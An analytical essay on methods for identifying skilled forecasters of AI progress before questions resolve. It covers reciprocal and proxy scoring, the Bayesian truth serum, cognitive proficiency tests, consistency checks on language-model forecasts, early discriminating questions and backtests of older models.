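Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 with 1,284 paid online participants, who answered ten questions about the end of that month, on subjects such as Covid-19, the weather and oil prices. One randomly chosen group competed for prizes under the Brier score. Another, the reciprocal group, competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group received no reward for accuracy. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53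 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the Brier group did slightly better than the reciprocal group (−0.61 against −0.51, p = 0.03).

So the reciprocal score motivated people about as well as the Brier score did. But the experiment didn't test whether the people with the best reciprocal scores are later the most accurate, which is what someone choosing a forecaster needs to know. It also used topics that the panel was good at forecasting. Superforecasters who answered the same questions scored −0.87, well ahead of everyone else.

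In a second study, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters predicted American deaths from Covid-19 under various policies. Their forecasts converged, and Karger and colleagues argue that the resulting policy advice holds up in hindsight. The convergence itself is weak evidence, because forecasters score better when they converge.

Reciprocal scoring can also penalize forecasters for using what they know. A forecaster who has read an obscure article gains nothing by using it if the other team hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. That calculation doesn't apply to secrets inside AI companies, such as GPT-4's benchmark scores before its release. Reciprocal scoring would have rewarded anyone who knew them for forecasting as if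 they didn't.

### When the whole panel is wrong

Proxy scoring, a related method, needs only forecasters' usual probabilities, with no second prediction. The organiser scores these against the crowd's combined forecast instead of the outcome. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes the standard version, which uses the squared distance from the crowd's forecast. Surrogate scoring is similar but adds a statistical model of how people form their forecasts.

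Good evidence supports agreement-based scores on ordinary questions. Atanasov and Himmelstein sort the known signs of forecasting skill into five categories, roughly from strongest to weakest: past accuracy, agreement-based scores, behaviour on the platform, psychological tests and subject expertise. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a post in the newsletter *Telling the Future*, says that agreement-based scores have proved almost as good as real outcomes for evaluating forecasters.

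Methods that score forecasters against a crowd work because the crowd's errors tend to cancel. The mathematical model Karger and colleagues use to justify reciprocal scoring assumes that each person receives an independent piece of evidence centred on the truth. If everyone's evidence is instead centred 20 points too low, adding more forecasters makes the crowd's estimate more precise but doesn't correct the bias.

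Suppose the true chance of the event Ann and Raj are forecasting is 30%. Raj's expected Brier score is then 0.2125 and Ann's is 0.2676. Lower is better, so Raj is the better forecaster on this question. But Ann did far better on the reciprocal score, which is based on the other team's median. Raj could improve his reciprocal score by reporting 5% instead of his real opinion.

More questions won't necessarily fix this. Let *f* and *g* be the two forecasts, *p* the true chance and *c* the crowd's estimate. Scoring against the crowd changes the expected gap between the forecasters by

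2(f − g)(p − c).

This term averages out over many questions if the crowd's errors are unrelated to which forecaster is higher. But if the crowd is nearly always too low on AI, *p* − *c* is positive and the term counts against the more bullish forecaster on nearly every question. For Raj, the term is 2 × 0.19 × 0.25 = 0.095, which turns an expected lead of 0.055 into a deficit of 0.040.

Karger and colleagues recognise that forecasters might skew their answers if they expect the others to be biased. They reply that forecasters have no reason to expect bias from a panel with a strong record. On AI questions forecasters do have some reason to expect it, because superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress in the 2022 tournament.

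The choice of panel can therefore decide who looks skilled. In a pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, eight AI experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chances of several extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' medians were all above 18%, and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. A forecaster who said 15% would look good when compared with the experts but poor when compared with the superforecasters. An organiser could choose panellists who have been right about AI, but the panel is meant to help find such people in the first place.

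Bots make it harder to judge forecasters before questions resolve. A bot that copies the crowd's forecast gets a perfect proxy score, and bots built on the same model may agree because they share its mistakes.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends agreement-based scores as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores. It also proposes using them to judge qualities that have no outcome to check against, such as how insightful an explanation is or how informative a question would be. This use seems safer, since a score for predicting how a panel will rate an explanation isn't meant to measure whether the panel is right about AI.

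### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

The Bayesian truth serum is designed to avoid rewarding simple agreement. People give their own answer and predict how everyone else will answer, and answers that are more common than predicted earn a higher score. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. If they do, people who don't share an opinion will tend to underestimate how common it is, so someone who holds it can expect it to be more common than the group predicts.

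Suppose 30% of a panel say that AI will do most research by 2040, but the panel had predicted that only 20% would. The main part of the score is the logarithm of the actual share divided by the predicted share. A "yes" earns ln(0.30/0.20), or 0.41, and a "no" earns ln(0.70/0.80), or −0.13. The minority does better even though most of the panel disagrees with it. (The full method averages the predictions in a particular way and adds a reward for predicting the shares well.)

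This method could help with AI if a bullish minority knows something that most of the panel doesn't. But an answer can also be surprisingly common because enthusiasm has spread faster than people realised. Karger and colleagues cite research in which the method made answers to online surveys more honest, though honest answers can still be wrong. Atanasov and Himmelstein leave the method out of their comparison, along with other peer-prediction methods, because it needs the extra prediction. It therefore can't be applied to old forecasts that didn't include that prediction.

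### Tests for forecasters

An organiser could also test people before they make any forecasts. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu studied a geopolitical tournament over two seasons in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) and found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho say in a talk, *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool* (2021), that past accuracy predicts future accuracy better than anything else.

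The most developed test takes an hour. According to its preprint, *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, it explains 75% of the variance in people's accuracy on a wide variety of events, a correlation of about 0.87. The top 20% of people who took it forecast about as well as known superforecasters. Only the test's cognitive tasks give an immediate result, because the rest of the test consists of real forecasting questions, which take a month or more to resolve. According to the newsletter post, which seems to describe an earlier version, the whole test explains more than 60% of the variance and the cognitive tasks alone explain about 40%, a correlation of about 0.63.

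The tasks include continuing a series of numbers and updating a probability after new evidence. Another tests whether people think 9 in 100 is a bigger chance than 1 in 10 because nine is more than one. People who were more sensitive to base rates and better at updating probabilities tended to forecast more accurately, even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence.

Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, shorten the process by choosing each person's next task from the results so far. In the core of their model, the expected score on a task is

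1 / (1 + e^−(β + αθ)),

where θ is the person's ability, β is how easy the task is and α is how strongly it depends on ability. Take two people with abilities of 1 and 2, and set α to 1. On an easy task (β = 2) they would score about 95% and 98%, so the result hardly separates them. On a hard one (β = −1) they would score 50% and 73%. Giving strong candidates more easy tasks wastes their time.

The correlation of 0.87 comes from a group that includes many weak forecasters, so it doesn't settle who should forecast AI. It would be lower among people who are all fairly good. If the candidates' test scores varied only half as much as in the original group, the correlation would fall to about 0.65. According to the newsletter post, the test is better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best ones, and about a third of superforecasters scored below its 75th percentile.

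The tests may also measure the wrong skills for forecasting AI, since someone who continues a number series perfectly may still not know whether an AI trend will last. Merkle and colleagues checked their tests against questions on economics, politics and popular entertainment, all about quantities with past data to extrapolate. They also assume that one number can describe a person's ability on every task, which they say is surely incorrect.

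Superforecasters are a common standard for these tests, so a test may select people who share their blind spots. Subject expertise came last of the five categories in Atanasov and Himmelstein's ordering, but AI experts did better than superforecasters on the AI benchmarks from the 2022 tournament, so the order could be different for AI. Researchers could give the test to people who have already forecast AI progress and see whether it predicts their forecasting scores. They should be cautious about using it on bots, because a language model may have seen so many similar puzzles in training that a high score is weak evidence of how well it forecasts.

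### Probabilities that contradict each other

Some forecasts can be proven wrong before their questions resolve. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 50% chance of passing a certain test by the end of 2027 and a 40% chance of passing it by the end of 2028. If AI passes by the end of 2027, it has also passed by the end of 2028, so the later date can't have the lower probability.

A trader could exploit this if the forecaster were willing to buy and sell $1 contracts at those prices. The trader sells her the 2027 contract for 50 cents and buys the 2028 contract from her for 40 cents, which leaves him 10 cents ahead at the start:

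| When AI passes the test | Trader pays her | She pays the trader | Trader's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | $1 | $1 | $0.10 |
| During 2028 | $0 | $1 | $1.10 |
| Later or never | $0 | $0 | $0.10 |

She loses at least 10 cents in every case.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turn this into a score, based on the profit a trader could guarantee against a standard automated market. For an event given a probability *a* and its opposite given *b*, the profit is

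−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

Probabilities of 50% and 60% add up to 110% instead of 100%, which gives a score of 0.010, the threshold for failing the check. Probabilities of 89% and 1% add up to 90%, so they are also 10 points off, but they score 0.057 because errors near 0% or 100% cost more in such a market.

The researchers ran language models from 2024 through ten kinds of check, with one set of questions from forecasting platforms and another written from news articles. They then compared each model's inconsistency with its Brier score. A positive correlation means that less consistent models were also less accurate:

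| Measure | Correlation on platform questions | Correlation on news questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| The same question reworded | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on MMLU, a general exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Of the ten checks, the one on conditional probabilities did best. It tests whether the chance of one event, multiplied by the chance of a second event if the first happens, equals the chance of both. Its strong result on both sets is encouraging, though picking the best of ten checks usually overstates somewhat how good that check is.

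The last row is a reason for caution, because on this measure the combined checks tracked accuracy only slightly better than a general exam did. Much of the correlation may therefore mean that better models do better at everything. A different measure of inconsistency gave higher combined correlations, 0.85 and 0.66. Paleka and colleagues note that they tested only a limited selection of models, so the pattern may not hold for newer ones.

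*Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) cites recent evidence that among people, too, those with more coherent forecasts tend to be more accurate. The paper also develops a questionnaire to measure how well someone applies the rules of probability.

### Does making forecasts consistent improve them?

If consistency caused accuracy, fixing contradictions should improve forecasts. The simplest repair for the example above is to move both probabilities to 45%. This always lowers the total squared error on the two questions, by 0.105 if AI passes during 2028 and by only 0.005 otherwise. But it can make one of the two forecasts worse. If the true chances are 30% by 2027 and 40% by 2028, the 2028 forecast was exactly right before the repair moved it to 45%.

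Paleka and colleagues built a system that adjusted a model's forecasts by asking the model related questions. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks the system used, but didn't reliably make them more accurate or improve their results on other checks.

A newer method, described in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), had better results. It starts with a ForecastBench question and uses a language model to write several logically related ones. GPT-5.1 researches and forecasts each question separately. A smaller model then reads all the forecasts and their reasoning, and revises each forecast. The researchers trained this smaller model to be accurate and consistent without moving too far from the original forecasts.

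On 1,587 questions published from May to July 2026, the method lowered the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1375, an improvement of 9.3%. It also reduced the three kinds of inconsistency by 82–90%. The comparisons with other versions are more revealing:

| Version | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% |
| Without training for consistency | −9.7% |
| With ten forecasts of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% |
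| Plain average of ten forecasts | −6.6% |
| Smallest change that makes the forecasts fully consistent | −2.8% |
| Without the reasoning behind the forecasts | −2.7% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the forecasts fully consistent | +4.0% |

Accuracy was just as good when the researchers left out the consistency training, and almost as good when the model never saw a related question. Most of the gain must therefore have come from training a model to weigh several pieces of reasoning. The two versions that removed every contradiction did worse than the full method, and one did worse than no repair. Yuan and colleagues value consistency apart from accuracy, because contradictory forecasts are of little use to someone making a decision. That is a good reason, but it doesn't make consistency a measure of accuracy.

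A forecaster can satisfy every rule of probability and still be badly wrong. Suppose one person gives AI a 2% chance of automating most research by 2030, 5% by 2035 and 10% by 2040, and another says 40%, 70% and 85%. Both sets of forecasts are consistent, but they can't both be close to the truth. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes several of the consistency checks.

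Consistency checks can immediately expose careless reasoning in forecasts about AI. Paleka and colleagues have already published 3,000 checks on forecasts that resolve in 2028. But forecasters who disagree about AI mostly disagree about how fast it will improve, and consistency checks can't show which of them is right.

### Early questions on which rivals disagree

A question that resolves early can help us decide which forecasters to trust only if they give it different probabilities. In the pilot survey, for example, AI experts gave a median probability of 20% that AI progress would speed up threefold before 2029, while superforecasters gave 8%. The survey measured progress in "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms.

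Bayes' rule shows how much the answer should change our trust in each group. Say we start with a 50% chance that the experts are right and a 50% chance that the superforecasters are. If the speed-up happens, the odds become 20 to 8 in the experts' favour, so their chance of being right rises to 71%. If it doesn't happen, the odds become 80 to 92, and their chance falls only to 47%. Both groups expected no speed-up, so that result would barely change our trust in either.

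Questions are more useful when forecasters disagree more about them. If one forecaster gives an event 60% and her rival gives it 20%, the chance that she is the one to trust rises from 50% to 75% if it happens and falls to 33% if it doesn't. Five independent results that each favoured her by 3 to 1 would give odds of 243 to 1. But if one breakthrough caused all five, the right odds might be not much more than 3 to 1.

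A question can also matter because its answer would bring the two groups' forecasts closer together. METR reports that their forecasts of a speed-up were much closer when they supposed that AI was already beating human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. The experts' median was then 20.5% and the superforecasters' was 18%, with nearly all the movement coming from the superforecasters. Supposing high scores on RE-Bench, which tests research tasks that take about a day, had no such effect. Many people in both groups already expected those scores by 2027.

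Even when the experts and superforecasters assumed that progress had sped up threefold or tenfold, they gave very different probabilities to the extreme events. The experts generally took a threefold speed-up to imply AGI and expected AGI to change energy use enormously. The superforecasters were split on whether such a speed-up implied AGI, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes. The survey was small, and some people seem to have interpreted the questions differently, so these figures are only suggestive.

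This limits how much we can learn from an early question. Suppose the experts give some disaster an 18% chance and the superforecasters give it 0.5%. If we trust both equally, our estimate is about 9%. An early result that favours the experts by 3 to 1 would raise it to 14%, and one that favours the superforecasters by 2 to 1 would instead lower it to 6%. Even these modest changes are justified only if whoever is right about the early question is also more likely to be right about the disaster. A forecaster could easily be right about the speed of AI progress and wrong about what it leads to. In the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-run risk.

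The best early questions would therefore be about consequences as well as capabilities. For example, the experts and superforecasters could predict how much energy use or research output would change in the year after AI starts to beat people at month-long research projects, if it does.

### Testing old models on later AI progress

A language model whose training ended in 2022 hasn't seen the AI results of 2023 to 2026, so researchers could ask it to forecast them and score the answers at once, which they couldn't do with people. Researchers could also rerun the model with different instructions. For example, running it with and without the advice to favour the status quo would show whether that advice makes forecasts about AI too low.

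Wu and colleagues ran a version of this test by asking models to estimate the dates of scientific results that came after the models' training cutoffs. A better version would also include advances that people expected but that never happened, which their test left out.

Leakage is a danger here, as in other backtests, particularly if the model can search the web. Training a forecaster on the old questions also leaks information. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that is trained on who won an election and then asked to forecast the primaries. Similarly, training a model on an AI benchmark score from 2025 shows it that AI had passed every lower score by then.

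More importantly, all the questions would come from the same few years of fast progress. Developers could test hundreds of prompts and end up choosing the one that predicts the fastest progress, which would seem very accurate until progress slowed. An old model is also much weaker than the ones people now use, and its successor may not share its bias.

### What each method assumes

| Method | What has to be true | How it can fail on AI |
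|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal and proxy scores | The panel's errors mostly cancel | Most of the panel underestimates progress |
| Bayesian truth serum | Surprisingly common answers reflect knowledge | They reflect a fashion |
| Proficiency tests | The same skills work on every subject | AI needs knowledge or judgment that the tests miss |
| Consistency checks | Careful reasoning leads to accurate forecasts | A consistent view starts from the wrong rate of progress |
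| Early questions | Being right early predicts being right later | A forecaster is right about progress but wrong about its effects |
| Backtests of old models | Past AI progress resembles future progress | The trend changes |

Using several methods together helps only if they fail for different reasons. A reciprocal score based on a superforecaster panel and a test that superforecasters do well on may both favour the same kind of person, in which case passing both is not much stronger evidence of skill than passing one. Early questions and backtests are the only methods in the table that compare forecasts with what happens in AI. They could reveal an error that a whole panel shares, although a few years of unusually fast or slow progress could skew their results.
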